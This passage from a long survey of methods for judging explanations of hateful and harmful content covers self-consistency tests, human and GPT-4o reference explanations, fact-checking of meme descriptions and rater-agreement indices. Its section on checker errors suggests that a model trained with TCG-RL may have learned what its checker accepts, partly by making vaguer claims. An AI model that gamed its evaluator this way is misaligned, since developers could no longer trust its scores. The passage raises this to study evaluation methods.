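Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests do not measure faithfulness either. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another, so they show only whether its answers and explanations are consistent. A model could produce matching answers and explanations through quite different internal processes. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

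To support this, they ran several existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed from test to test. They also developed a measure that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two. This measure gets closer to the model's workings, but they describe it as another measure of self-consistency. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from November 2026, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

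The objection mainly limits what a passed test can show. A failed test is more informative but not conclusive, because an inserted word can change a decision indirectly by making other words more important. In the greyish building example, the failed test reveals a gap in the explanation that no rater could have noticed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that any check of an explanation be able to refute it. Raters can refute the claim that a meme contains a flag by looking at the meme, but they can't refute the claim that the flag led the annotators to choose "hateful", because they would see the same things if that claim were false.

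Some evidence links plausibility to faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measures faithfulness by activation patching, which means replacing some of a model's internal values and observing how its output changes. This measure correlated positively with plausibility scores from GPT-4o, although the researchers urge caution because the sample was small. Ratings may therefore be weak evidence of faithfulness when a model explains its own decisions. This does not apply to the reference explanations in MemeXplain and PropXplain, because GPT-4o and o1 wrote them without having made any decision.

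### The reply that an explanation is a justification

A defender of the references can accept all this and reply that the references were never meant to report anyone's thoughts. On this view, a label-conditioned explanation is a justification, like a written court ruling. When three judges dismiss a claim, one may write the reasons for all three, even if the other two were persuaded by something else. Lawyers who criticise the ruling look for errors of fact or law, and seldom ask whether it records what the judges were thinking.

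People also write explanations of harmful content when they already know the label. For *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes*, Hee, Chong and Lee (2023) recruited four native English speakers to write down why memes were hateful, after other people had labelled the memes hateful. If writing to a known label disqualifies GPT-4o's explanations as references, it disqualifies these human-written ones too.

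For some purposes, a good justification is all that readers need. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model may have memorised the answer, but the student learns more from seeing the multiplication. Similarly, a reader who wants to recognise propaganda benefits from learning that a phrase appeals to fear, whatever the annotators' reasons for labelling it. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) also holds that faithfulness cannot be the only criterion for such explanations.

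A developer looking for faults in a classifier needs more than a sound justification for a label. Suppose the classifier flags a post because of its dialect, and the explanation cites an insult that the post contains. The justification is sound, but it would lead the developer to overlook the bias. The Digital Services Act also requires more, since a statement of reasons must include the facts and circumstances behind the decision.

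Accepting this reply means giving up "faithfulness" as the guidelines use the word. If an explanation need not report anyone's reasoning, a high score cannot show that it is true to the actual reasoning used for classification. The 4.64 for the Arabic explanations in MemeXplain then becomes a second plausibility score, with some extra weight on relevance. Researchers could replace this scale with a question that raters can answer, such as whether the explanation applies the written policy correctly to the item. Readers can also check whether an explanation is grounded in the visible content of the meme, which is the group's later definition of faithfulness.

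The comparison with a court ruling also makes it more important that the label is right. A ruling that argues well for the wrong outcome is a bad ruling, whereas a report of a mistaken decision can still be accurate. Anyone who defends the references as justifications would therefore want raters to consider whether the label is right, but raters were told in the guidelines for the memes that they did not have to.

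## The view that explanations of harm have no single correct version

People can agree that a comment is harmful and still disagree about why. One reader may object to what a joke says about immigrants and another to what it says about women, and both can be right. A reference explanation then records only one of several good answers, and a model that gives a different one loses points. This argument applies whether GPT-4o or a person wrote the reference.

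Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (now titled *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*). They argue that researchers cannot assume human annotations are "gold" for toxicity, because people understand it differently and often cannot express their understanding by highlighting words or writing a short reason. They also don't think collecting explanations from several people solves the problem, since it is unclear how to compare varied human explanations with a model's.

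### Different reasons for the same verdict

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a dataset of Reddit comments in six languages, provides some of the best evidence that reasons vary. Three annotators read each comment in its thread and described its main toxic implication, if they found one. They then answered questions about that implication, such as whom it concerned and whether it was about their nature, behaviour or situation. A template turned the answers into a sentence like "Belgian police has negative behavior".

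Agreement among the annotators was modest. Their Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.42 on whether a comment was potentially toxic. It averaged only 0.24 on the type of implication, counting only comments in which all three annotators had found an implication.

Schouten and colleagues looked more closely at 47 English comments whose toxic implication all three annotators had noticed. The three template sentences matched for only 4% of these comments. The annotators then compared their answers, corrected mistakes and classified the differences that remained. Mistakes explained the differences for about another 6% of the comments. For 32%, the annotators considered one another's answers equally correct. For 36%, they disagreed but accepted that the other readings were valid, and for most of the remaining fifth they did not agree that the other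 readings were valid.

One comment, about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, criticises President Erdoğan for abandoning secularism and mentions the idea that God is punishing the country. One annotator took its main implication to be that Muslim Turks had come to harm, another that Erdoğan behaves badly, and the third that his government does. All three answers were accepted as correct.

The sample is small, and the annotators were judging their own disagreements, which may have made them generous. The task also asked for one main implication. A 100-word explanation could have covered all three readings of the earthquake comment, so some of the variety comes from lack of space. Lack of space does not explain the 36% of comments where the annotators understood the text itself differently, and a single reference explanation for those comments has to be based on one reading.

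### Testing a model's reasons without a reference

Mothilal and colleagues do not use reference explanations. They treat an explanation as an argument and take their standards from informal logic, the study of reasoning in ordinary language. Those standards require an argument's premises to be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The first version of the paper described the ideal as the explanation that a rational human would give under ideal conditions. "Argument-based consistency" is the better name, because the test involves no human explanations and only compares a model's answers with one another.

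The test has three stages:

1. The model reads a text, decides whether it is toxic and lists its reasons. The prompt asks for reasons that do not repeat each other and that together justify the decision.
2. The model sees the text again with all of these reasons and says whether the decision needs any more. One prompt asks about further reasons in the text itself, and another about information from outside it.
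3. The model sees only some of the reasons. If it called the text toxic, it gets one reason at a time and should answer that this reason is enough. If it called the text non-toxic, it gets all the reasons but one and should answer that something is missing.

The third stage treats "toxic" and "non-toxic" verdicts differently because one threat or slur can make a text toxic, whereas a text is non-toxic only if it contains no harm of any kind. Each reason for a "non-toxic" verdict rules out one kind of harm, so an explanation that omits a reason fails to rule out that kind.

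Six measures summarise the answers. They combine the model's confidence, which Mothilal and colleagues calculate from the probabilities it gave to its own words, with the similarity in meaning between the reasons and the text or between one reason and another. For the third stage the two parts are multiplied. In simplified form,

sufficiency of single reasons = C × (1 − N),

where C is the model's confidence that the one reason is enough, and N is the amount of new information in any further reasons it adds. A model that confidently answers "this is enough" and then produces three new reasons gets a low score. For non-toxic texts, new information is welcome, so the measure multiplies the confidence that something is missing by N.

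The researchers tested three Llama models from Meta and Ministral-8B from Mistral. They drew 1,024 texts from each of five datasets, most of them toxic: online comments, HateXplain posts, two sets of passages written partly by language models, and one set written by GPT-3. The table gives the average over the five datasets.

| Measure | Better if | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Ministral 8B |
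|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance and confidence of the reasons | high | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Variety of the reasons | high | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Reasons in the text left unused at first | low | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Outside information left unused at first | low | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Sufficiency of single reasons (toxic) | high | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
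| Necessity of each reason (non-toxic) | high | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

All four models gave relevant reasons at first, but only the largest, Llama 70B, usually left its list unchanged. It answered that the list was complete in about 90% of cases or more, and its poor scores for unused information come from the few texts for which it added reasons. Ministral 8B called its list complete only three times in the whole experiment. Llama 8B often called its list complete but still gave more reasons for at least 80% of the texts.

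In the third stage, even Llama 70B classified a single reason as sufficient for only 8% to 30% of the texts it had labeled toxic, depending on the dataset. Llama 8B did so for 73% to 81%, but again tended to add new reasons. Ministral's relatively good score for necessity means little, because its outputs included requests for more reasons whatever the verdict. The two weakest models often did not answer the question and only repeated that the text was toxic.

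Mothilal and colleagues conclude that the results cast serious doubt on how well language models reason about toxicity, but the prompts make this conclusion less secure. Each prompt in the second and third stages asks whether more reasons are required and then tells the model to provide any additional reasons it has identified. A model can sensibly answer that no more are required and still list some. It also answers each prompt in a new conversation, so it has no record of having written the reasons itself. All four models date from 2024, and current models would be much less likely to ignore the question of whether more reasons are required.

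The requirement that each reason be sufficient on its own is also debatable. In the invented post about the smell of garlic in the stairwell, neither the complaint about the smell nor the mention of a family's foreign origin makes the post hateful by itself. The case for "hateful" depends on the post connecting the two. Many memes work the same way, pairing a harmless picture with a harmless caption. A model would be right to judge either half insufficient, but this measure would count that answer against it.

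Consistency is also a weaker standard than correctness. Ministral 8B classified the sentence "the notion that science is a male endeavor is scientifically sound" as non-toxic and gave as its reasons that the sentence attacks nobody personally and promotes no harm. Mothilal and colleagues list the model's later answer as nonsensical because it did not address the question about missing reasons. A proper answer to that question would have improved the model's score without changing the verdict or the reasons. The researchers say that they do not evaluate the values behind an explanation. They did check that the measures respond to obvious damage (replacing some reasons with reasons for other texts lowered the relevance score by 17%), but they had no human judgements to compare the scores with.

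The method could therefore partly replace a reference for evaluation, but not for training, because it produces no text for a smaller model to learn from. It also requires access to a model's word probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide.

### References written by people

Others accept that explaining harm takes judgement and conclude that people should write the references. Readers who know a community's history can recognise an allusion that a model misses. Human references also avoid the advantage that model-written references can give to models with a similar style. Kasu, Biradar and colleagues (2026) suspected this problem in *HateMirage*, where they compared small models against references by GPT-4. Microsoft's Phi-3 did unusually well, and they point out that systems like GPT-4 had influenced the training of the Phi models, so some of its success may have come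 from a similar style.

*Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* is the largest effort with memes. Four people wrote 3,304 explanations for 3,228 memes. They could see what kind of group each meme attacked and how, along with names and places that a Google tool had recognised in the picture, and they looked up unfamiliar references. They first completed four practice rounds, rating one another's explanations and discussing the weak ones.

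The reasons, which average fewer than 14 words, had to follow one of two patterns. Most begin with a verb and a target, such as "mocks the females by", and end with the hateful implication. One meme combines a picture of a wax figure of Anne Frank with a joke about smelling gas from an oven. The recorded reason is "Disrespects the jews by downplaying the burning of jews during the holocaust". This is right, but it does not mention Anne Frank, so a reader who does not recognise her will not learn how the picture contributes.

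The annotators rated one another's reasons for 1,200 memes and scored them 4.81 out of 5 on average for relevance, or how accurately a reason reflects the implied hate. In a later test, raters saw human and model reasons for the same memes in scrambled order. The human reasons scored 4.35 and the best model's scored 3.11. That model was a version of T5, a much older system than GPT-4o, so the gap is weak evidence about models in use today.

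People who write these explanations spend weeks reading hateful material. Hee and colleagues limited each annotator's weekly work and advised annotators to stop if they felt overwhelmed. Kasu and colleagues say they used GPT-4 because of this burden.

### Comparisons between human and model texts

*HateMirage* contains 4,530 social media comments that spread hatred through false claims, such as that a country released a virus on purpose. GPT-4 named each comment's target, its author's intent and its likely social implication, using the comment and material from fact-checkers. To check these explanations, trained annotators wrote their own for 500 random comments and did not have to agree with GPT-4.

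On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, GPT-4's version scored above 90% against the human one for 208 of the targets, 7 of the intents and none of the implications. Kasu and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 identifies targets reliably but struggles with wider social consequences.

The numbers alone do not support that conclusion. A target is usually one or two words long, so two correct answers will often be identical. An implication is a prediction of about 15 words about what a comment may do to society, and many different predictions can be reasonable. For a comment calling the coronavirus a scam by a political party and a foreign country, GPT-4 wrote that it could fuel public anger against both. Someone else might have written that it could lead people to ignore medical advice, which is also plausible but would not be 90% similar. Telling bad implications from different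 ones would require two people to write implications for the same comments independently. If they reached 90% similarity with each other on 200 of the 500 comments, GPT-4's count of zero would be strong evidence that its implications were bad. Two people would probably come close to zero as well, but Kasu and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

Ratings avoid this problem because a rater can accept an answer that nobody else wrote. Two annotators rated GPT-4's texts for 100 comments from 1 to 5. Most targets received between 4 and 5, intents were close to 4, and implications fell between 3 and 4. The implications therefore seem somewhat weaker, but far from the complete failure one might infer from a count of zero.

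In *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024), ten professional linguistic annotators rated explanations of 50 harmful memes. Two language models, LLaVA and ChatGPT, wrote some of the explanations, and the people whom Hee and colleagues had recruited wrote the others. The annotators rated the human explanations lower.

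| Written by | Informativeness | Soundness | Persuasiveness | Readability | Conciseness | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.64 | 2.94 | 2.78 | 3.96 | 4.30 | 14 |
| LLaVA | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.75 | 3.99 | 3.25 | 125 |
| ChatGPT | 4.01 | 3.97 | 3.76 | 3.95 | 3.12 | 181 |

The last column makes the comparison very lopsided, so these results don't prove that language models explain memes better than people do. Lin and colleagues defined informativeness as providing new information, such as background and context, and the fixed patterns had left the human writers almost no room for either. The raters did not find the human texts badly written, since they gave both kinds of text equal scores for readability.

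Brevity may also explain the score of 2.94 for soundness, though the link is less clear because a short statement can be valid. Lin and colleagues defined soundness as seeming "valid and logical", and a text that gives only the conclusion contains little logic to judge. They also complain that the human texts do not explain how picture and caption work together. The raters in the earlier study, who judged only whether a reason reflected the hate in the meme, gave texts from the same collection 4.35. The most likely explanation is that the human reasons were mostly right but too brief to convince.

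A fair comparison would ask people for 100 words about the picture, the caption and the connection between them, or ask the models to fill in the human writers' pattern. Neither study did this. The result is still evidence against using these human texts as references for longer explanations. A model trained on them would learn to write 14-word explanations, and a good 100-word explanation would contain much that the reference lacks.

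Lin and colleagues treat neither kind of text as the standard, writing that harmful memes generally have no gold explanation because people can express an explanation in so many ways. Their claim is more modest than that of Mothilal and colleagues, since it concerns wording and not disagreement about harm. Raters or a measure that recognises paraphrases can handle different wording, but neither can determine which of two conflicting readings belongs in the reference.

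### Several references for one item

An obvious compromise is to collect several references for each item and accept an explanation that comes close to any of them. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are three people's explanations of a meme, the score of a new explanation e is

score(e) = max(sim(e, r₁), sim(e, r₂), sim(e, r₃)),

where sim is any measure of similarity. An explanation that matches only r₃ then does as well as one that matches only r₁.

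*ToxiREX* shows why comparing an explanation with those of several annotators might matter. GPT-4o's template sentence matched at least one annotator's, exactly or with a small difference, for 23 of the 47 comments. With only one annotator as the reference, that number would have been the same or lower. GPT-4o found no implication in another 14 comments, which would count as misses however many references there were. For the remaining 10, its sentence didn't match any annotator's.

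Schouten and colleagues also scored models on separate parts of the annotation in three ways: against every annotator, against one chosen at random, and against the closest one. The choice made little difference, possibly because often only one or two of a comment's three annotators had described a toxic implication, which left fewer than three references to compare.

More references also bring in more mistakes. Because the score is the maximum across references, one bad reference is enough to give a bad explanation a high score, so someone has to decide which readings are valid. The *ToxiREX* annotators went through their differences comment by comment, which was so laborious that they did it for only 47 of the 499 English comments. Scores from datasets with different numbers of references are not comparable, because adding a reference can raise a score but never lower it.

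Readers may benefit from more than one explanation too. Lin and colleagues asked ten people to judge whether 100 memes were harmful, and 58.5% of their judgments were correct. After they read one text arguing for "harmful" and another arguing for "harmless", 77.5% were correct. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because they were seeing the same memes for the second time and no group judged the memes twice without the texts. The gain is still large, given that at least one text in each pair defended the wrong label.

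The main obstacle is the work involved. Schouten and colleagues had people annotate just under 3,000 test comments and used GPT-4o to annotate each of the 125,000 training comments once. A similar division would suit MemeXplain. At ten minutes per text, the assumption used earlier, writing three human references for each of its 3,134 test memes would take nearly 1,570 hours. Keeping GPT-4o's explanation as one of the three would save about 520 hours and let researchers measure how often two people independently give a reason that GPT-4o left out.

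## The view that explanations should be checked claim by claim

Proponents of a fourth view want someone to check the factual details in an explanation one at a time. Two people can interpret a meme differently and both be right, but whether a man in it is holding a bottle of bleach has only one correct answer. An 85-word explanation may contain ten statements about a picture, and a rater who notices that one is false has to decide how much to deduct from a score out of 5. If the rater gives a 4, nobody can tell from the score which statement was false, or whether the explanation was accurate but slightly short on detail.

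One wrong detail can change a model's verdict. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a meme from the COVID-19 pandemic that shows a man with a bottle of bleach. The captions call the bleach medicine and say it kills the virus. A model read both captions correctly but mistook the bottle for a container of cough drops, and concluded that the meme was a harmless political joke.

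### Facts about the picture

Wang and colleagues adapted an earlier test for image descriptions, FaithScore, which has three steps:

1. A language model marks each part of the explanation as descriptive or analytical and sets the analytical parts aside.
2. The same model breaks the descriptive parts into atomic facts, each about a single object, colour, number, other property or relation.
3. A second model, which can process images, receives the meme with one fact at a time and answers whether the image supports it.

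If sᵢ is 1 when the image supports fact i and 0 when it does not, the visual evidence score of an explanation with n facts is

visual evidence score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

A model might write, "A woman in a green coat stands in front of two empty bread shelves and holds a baguette. The meme blames immigrants for the shortage." The second sentence is analytical, so the first step removes it. The first sentence makes five factual claims: there is a woman, her coat is green, there are two shelves, the shelves are empty, and she is holding a baguette. If the picture has three shelves and the woman is holding an umbrella, two claims are wrong and the score is 3/5, or 0.6. A human rater might still give this explanation a 4, because neither mistake affects the argument.

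The researchers used four collections of memes, on COVID-19, US politics, misogyny and the LGBTQ+ Pride movement. The table gives some of their results for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. Each cell contains the percentage of correct labels, followed by the average percentage of supported facts.

| Model and method | COVID-19 | US politics | Misogyny | Pride |
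|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain prompt | 66.4 / 73.3 | 56.9 / 76.4 | 71.4 / 81.4 | 60.2 / 75.7 |
| 32B, plain prompt | 60.5 / 69.1 | 60.3 / 74.5 | 69.3 / 80.6 | 62.5 / 73.8 |
| 7B, U-CoT+ | 72.0 / 63.9 | 57.1 / 68.4 | 71.4 / 77.9 | 60.9 / 68.5 |
| 7B, Thyme | 78.9 / 71.4 | 65.1 / 76.2 | 78.3 / 80.7 | 74.6 / 77.5 |
| 7B, TCG-RL | 78.0 / 94.5 | 65.3 / 97.0 | 77.3 / 97.8 | 76.8 / 95.8 |

With the plain prompt and no image tools, the image supported 73% to 81% of the facts the smaller model stated. U-CoT+ turns the meme into text before reasoning about it, and Thyme trains the model to crop and rotate the image as it reasons. TCG-RL is the researchers' own training method.

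More accurate labels did not reliably come with better descriptions. Apart from TCG-RL, the paper compares seven methods with the plain prompt on the four collections, using the 7B model. Labels became more accurate in 22 of these 28 comparisons, but the share of supported facts fell in 19 of those 22. Many of the changes are under one point, so the safest reading is that label accuracy and description accuracy are largely unrelated. The larger model also described the memes slightly less accurately than the smaller one on all four collections. Wang and colleagues tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger models may make fewer mistakes in their descriptions.

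All these models had to choose the label themselves, so the results concern explanations that accompany a prediction. They do not give an error rate for reference explanations written by a model that was given the label, such as GPT-4o's in MemeXplain. The method would work unchanged on those references, because it needs only the picture and the text.

### What the explanation blames

An explanation can describe a meme correctly and still misjudge what is harmful about it. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate a separate safety attribution score from three error rates:

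safety attribution score = 1 − (O + U + M) / 3.

O is the rate of unsupported accusations among harmless memes that the model called harmful. U is the rate of unsupported excuses among harmful memes that the model called harmless. M is the rate of wrong attributions among memes that the model correctly called harmful, such as naming a political party as the target of a meme that attacks an ethnic group. If O is 0.2, U is 0.1 and M is 0.3, the score is 0.8.

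A language model makes these judgements from the explanation alone, without the picture, and has to assume that every description in it is true. For O, its instructions count an accusation as an error only if no reasonable reader could accept it. For U, the explanation must mention something clearly harmful and then explain it away, so an explanation that misses a slur entirely is not counted. Most overlooked harm falls outside U, which undermines the paper's conclusion that models invent harm more often than they overlook it.

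Increasing the model's size helped more here than with the visual facts. With the plain prompt, the 7B model scored between 72.7% and 80.7%, and the 32B model scored between 80.5% and 89.4%.

For M, the judge's answer must match the dataset's annotation, which records the target, the type of misogyny or the stance, depending on the collection. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, matched the recorded stance for only 54.9% of the Pride memes that it correctly called harmful. Some of these mismatches may be different but valid readings. Unlike checking a colour, this part of the attribution check needs a reference, so it has the same weakness as any check against a single reference.

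Only M could be informative for label-conditioned explanations, because O and U count explanations of labels that differ from the recorded ones, and the model never chooses a label in this setting.

### Quoted words and protected groups

*HateXScore* breaks explanations of written posts into parts. It is the average of four components, each between 0 and 1:

- **Conclusion** is 1 if the explanation contains a clear verdict, such as "text is hateful".
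- **Quotation** measures whether the words that the explanation quotes matter to the model's decision. It is 0 if the explanation quotes nothing or the entire post.
- **Target group** is 1 if the explanation names a protected group and, for a hateful post, connects it with the hateful content. The default list of groups comes from the United Nations, but a platform can substitute its own.
- **Consistency** is 1 for a "hateful" verdict if the quotation component is at least 0.3 and the target group component is 1.

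For the quotation component, a program masks the quoted words and runs the model again. If p is the model's probability that the post is hateful, then for a "hateful" verdict

quotation = |p(original post) − p(masked post)|.

Suppose masking a slur lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.35. The quotation component is then 0.6, and if the other three are 1, the total is 0.9. Masking is a form of the input-change tests described earlier. Islam and colleagues ran a similar test on ARBITER. Deleting all the phrases it cited lowered its average probability of "unsafe" from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the data.

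The published formulas for "non-hateful" verdicts seem to contain a mistake. For these verdicts, the quotation component is 1 minus the difference, so it is high if the quoted words have little effect. But consistency requires the quotation component to be below 0.3, so no explanation can do well on both. The software probably follows another rule, because on one dataset, HASOC, GPT-4o's reported average for quotation is 0.85. Under the published formulas, it could be at most about 0.70, given GPT-4o's averages of 0.53 for target group and 0.95 for consistency.

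The researchers applied the measure to seven models and almost 16,000 posts from six datasets: HateXplain, HateCheck, Latent Hatred and HASOC, plus ToxiCN in Chinese and KOLD in Korean. GPT-4o had the highest total score on all six, between 0.83 and 0.94, but its labels on HASOC were the least accurate of any model's, at 56.2%. Google's Gemma 27B was the most accurate on HASOC, with 64.6% of its labels right, but its explanations scored only 0.64.

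The three experts judged whether each of 600 explanations quoted words that affected the classification and whether it named the right group. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.758 for quotation and 0.731 for target group. With *HateXScore* added as a fourth rater, the values rose slightly, to 0.783 and 0.746, so the program agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with one another. This agreement suggests that the program can replace a careful reader for these two judgments, but it is not independent evidence of what influenced GPT-4o, because the experts could only judge from reading whether a quotation mattered.

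The experts also judged whether each post was hateful. When GPT-4o's label differed from the dataset's, they agreed with GPT-4o in 74.8% of cases where its explanation scored above 0.5, and with the dataset in 77.3% of cases where it scored 0.5 or less. The measure could therefore help researchers find doubtful labels, although the experts had read the explanations and persuasive ones may have swayed them. To use it this way, researchers would have to let a model choose the label before asking for any label-conditioned explanation.

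### Rules in a written policy

Neither a true description nor an accurate quotation shows that a post breaks a rule. *ConsisGuard* adds a check against the policy and applies it to label-conditioned explanations. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, received a safety policy with 25 risk categories, a text and its correct label, and wrote an explanation. A model judge then gave two scores: G for how well the explanation applied the policy, and D for how well it supported the decision. The researchers combined them as

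consistency = λG + (1 − λ)D,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and discarded explanations below a threshold.

Filtering with each score slightly improved the guard model trained on the remaining explanations. Its average F1 for classifying prompts was 81.6% with the full filter, 79.9% without G and 80.9% without D. D probably removed fewer explanations, because a text written to justify a label will nearly always support it.

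*ConsisGuard* checks two properties, not individual claims, and its weighted average brings back part of the problem with overall scores because a high score on one property can offset a low score on the other. With equal weights, an explanation that gets 10 for supporting the decision and 4 for applying the policy averages 7. A higher average also did not guarantee better decisions. Another training method gave a higher consistency score on prompts (9.65 against 9.36 out of 10) but a lower F1 (80.7% against 81.6%). The researchers acknowledge that their judge may be biased and call for broader human validation.

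Asking a model to quote the policy exactly gives a checker something more definite to verify. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models posts from the social network Bluesky and a policy of about 3,000 words, which they divided into 177 rules. After a model had chosen a label, they asked it in a further message to copy the passages behind its decision word for word and add a short explanation. A text search can establish whether a passage is in the policy, so this step needs no model judge. The quotation would also help a platform state the contractual ground for a decision, as the Digital Services Act requires.

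Two careful readers may disagree about whether the passage applies to the post. Majumdar and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 4 with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own service had labelled. In one case, Gemma classified a crude insult involving Christ as intolerance towards Christians, while Qwen classified it as mere rudeness. For the posts on which the models disagreed, two of the researchers independently judged which model had found better policy support for its label. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, was only 0.25.

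Gemma never cited 50.3% of the rules and Qwen never cited 47.5%. This may not be a fault, because the policy also covers topics like copyright and attacks on the site's security, which probably rarely come up in these posts. The models looked for quotations only after deciding, which is a more serious limitation. The message also instructed them not to mention any alternatives they had considered, so a reader would not learn that another rule might have excused the post.

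### Errors by the checker

In most of these methods, another model decides whether a claim passes, and that model can be wrong. Let p be the true share of supported facts, a the chance that the checker accepts a supported fact, and b the chance that it accepts an unsupported one. The expected score is then

score = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

The plain prompt's results of 73% to 81% could come from errors in the explanations, errors by the checker, or both. For example, if 95% of the facts are right and the checker accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the score is 77%. The score is also 77% if 80% of the facts are right and the checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues report no comparison between their checker and human judgements.

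The paper's own examples give some cause for concern. One explanation includes the claim that Chris Barrie plays Rimmer in the television comedy *Red Dwarf*. The claim is true, but the paper counts it as a hallucination because the picture contains no credit for the actor. Many memes make sense only to people with such background knowledge. An explanation that correctly identifies Anne Frank could fail the same test if her name does not appear in the picture. In another example, the researchers could not read the captions themselves because the resolution was too low, so they adopted the checker's verdict.

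The checker also seems to be one of the tested models, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It rejected 14% to 24% of the facts in that model's explanations. The model may describe memes inaccurately but answer correctly when asked about a single detail. It is also possible that its yes-or-no answers are unreliable.

This matters most for TCG-RL, which raised the share of supported facts to between 94% and 98%. Training rewarded the model for scoring well under the same procedure that was later used to test it, so it may partly have learned what the checker accepts. It could also score well by making less specific claims. Its explanation of the bleach meme reaches the right verdict but refers to the bottle only as "a product". The score penalises false statements but not omissions, so the explanation loses no marks for leaving out "bleach", the most important word for a reader.

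A defender can reply that errors about small facts are much easier to measure than errors in an overall score. Anyone can look at the meme and say whether the coat is green. At ten seconds each, 2,000 facts would take one person about five and a half hours. The answers would provide estimates of a and b, and researchers could then correct the score:

p = (score − b) / (a − b).

### True statements that make a bad reason

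Even a perfect checker would pass some bad explanations. *HateXScore* gives full marks to an explanation of a post that says "white trash" is an insult to styrofoam and calls the Ku Klux Klan despicable. The explanation says the post is hateful because "white trash" is a slur against white people, a protected group. The quotation is accurate, and the group is on the list of protected groups. But the slur seems to be aimed at the Klan, and the annotators had labelled the post "non-hateful". None of the four components of *HateXScore* tests whether the post attacks people for being white or for belonging to the Klan.

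The visual evidence score has a similar gap because it covers only descriptions. In the reference for the Arabic meme about a father and son, the doubtful part is the claim of manipulation, which the first step would exclude because it is analytical.

Wang and colleagues score attribution separately for this reason, and the claim-by-claim view doesn't imply that true facts are enough. Once the facts have been checked, raters with the policy in front of them could judge whether the conclusion follows from those facts and the rule. They would still disagree about some posts, but no longer because one of them had overlooked an invented detail.

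A fact check could also cover explanations that no rater has seen. If each of MemeXplain's 22,490 explanations contains about ten visual facts, checking them all means roughly 225,000 yes-or-no questions, which a model could manage. People would then need to review only the explanations with rejected facts and a random sample of the others, including those in the training set.

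## What average scores and agreement figures can show

Both Qatar teams support their reference explanations with average scores and an index called r*wg, which measures how closely the raters agreed. The two measures are easy to confuse. Kmainasi and colleagues describe average ratings above 4.5 for the Arabic explanations as "indicating high agreement", but an average above 4.5 only means that most of the scores were high.

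### How the agreement index works

The index compares the variance of the raters' scores for an explanation with the largest variance that the scale allows. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters disagree most when half of them give a 1 and the other half a 5. Every score is then 2 points from the mean of 3, so the largest variance is 2² = 4. If S² is the variance among the actual raters, then

r*wg = 1 − S² / 4.

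Suppose three raters give an explanation a 3, a 4 and a 5. The mean is 4, and the squared distances from it are 1, 0 and 1. The sample variance S² is the sum of these squares divided by the number of raters minus one, or 2/2 = 1, which gives an index of 0.75. For ratings of 5, 5 and 4, the index is 0.92. The teams average the index over all the explanations in a set, but they do not specify whether they used the sample variance. Dividing by three instead of two would raise the first result from 0.75 to 0.83.

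Uniformly random ratings have an expected index of 0.5. A rater who picks each of the five scores equally often produces a variance of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2, and 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. O'Neill (2017) interprets 0.5 the same way in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*. An older index, r_wg, divides by 2 instead of 4, so uniformly random ratings have an expected score of 0.

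This affects what counts as good agreement. *Instrument for stress-related job analysis for hospital physicians*, which tests a questionnaire, uses a version of the older index and treats 0.70 as good agreement and 0.50 as moderate. For a single rating scale, the equivalent values of r*wg are 0.85 and 0.75. All the PropXplain figures, from 0.89 to 0.95, are good by this standard. Kmainasi and colleagues describe values above 0.83 for the Arabic memes as strong, but 0.83 corresponds to 0.66 on the older index, which is below the 0.70 threshold for good agreement.

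### Raters who ignore the explanation

Raters can easily agree more than they would by rating uniformly at random, because people rarely use the whole scale evenly. If three raters never read the explanation and each gave a 5 with probability 0.72 and a 4 otherwise, their expected average score would be 0.72 × 5 + 0.28 × 4 = 4.72. The variance would be 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20, so the expected index would be 1 − 0.20/4 = 0.95. Hasanain and colleagues report an average of 4.72 and an index of 0.94 for the faithfulness of the English explanations in PropXplain.

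The table repeats this calculation for all of PropXplain's averages. The last column shows the expected index for raters who choose between 4 and 5 at random, in the proportion that produces the reported average.

| Explanations and criterion | Average score | Reported index | Index for random 4s and 5s |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, faithfulness | 4.72 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| English, clarity | 4.76 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
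| English, plausibility | 4.71 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| English, informativeness | 4.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Arabic, faithfulness | 4.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Arabic, clarity | 4.49 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
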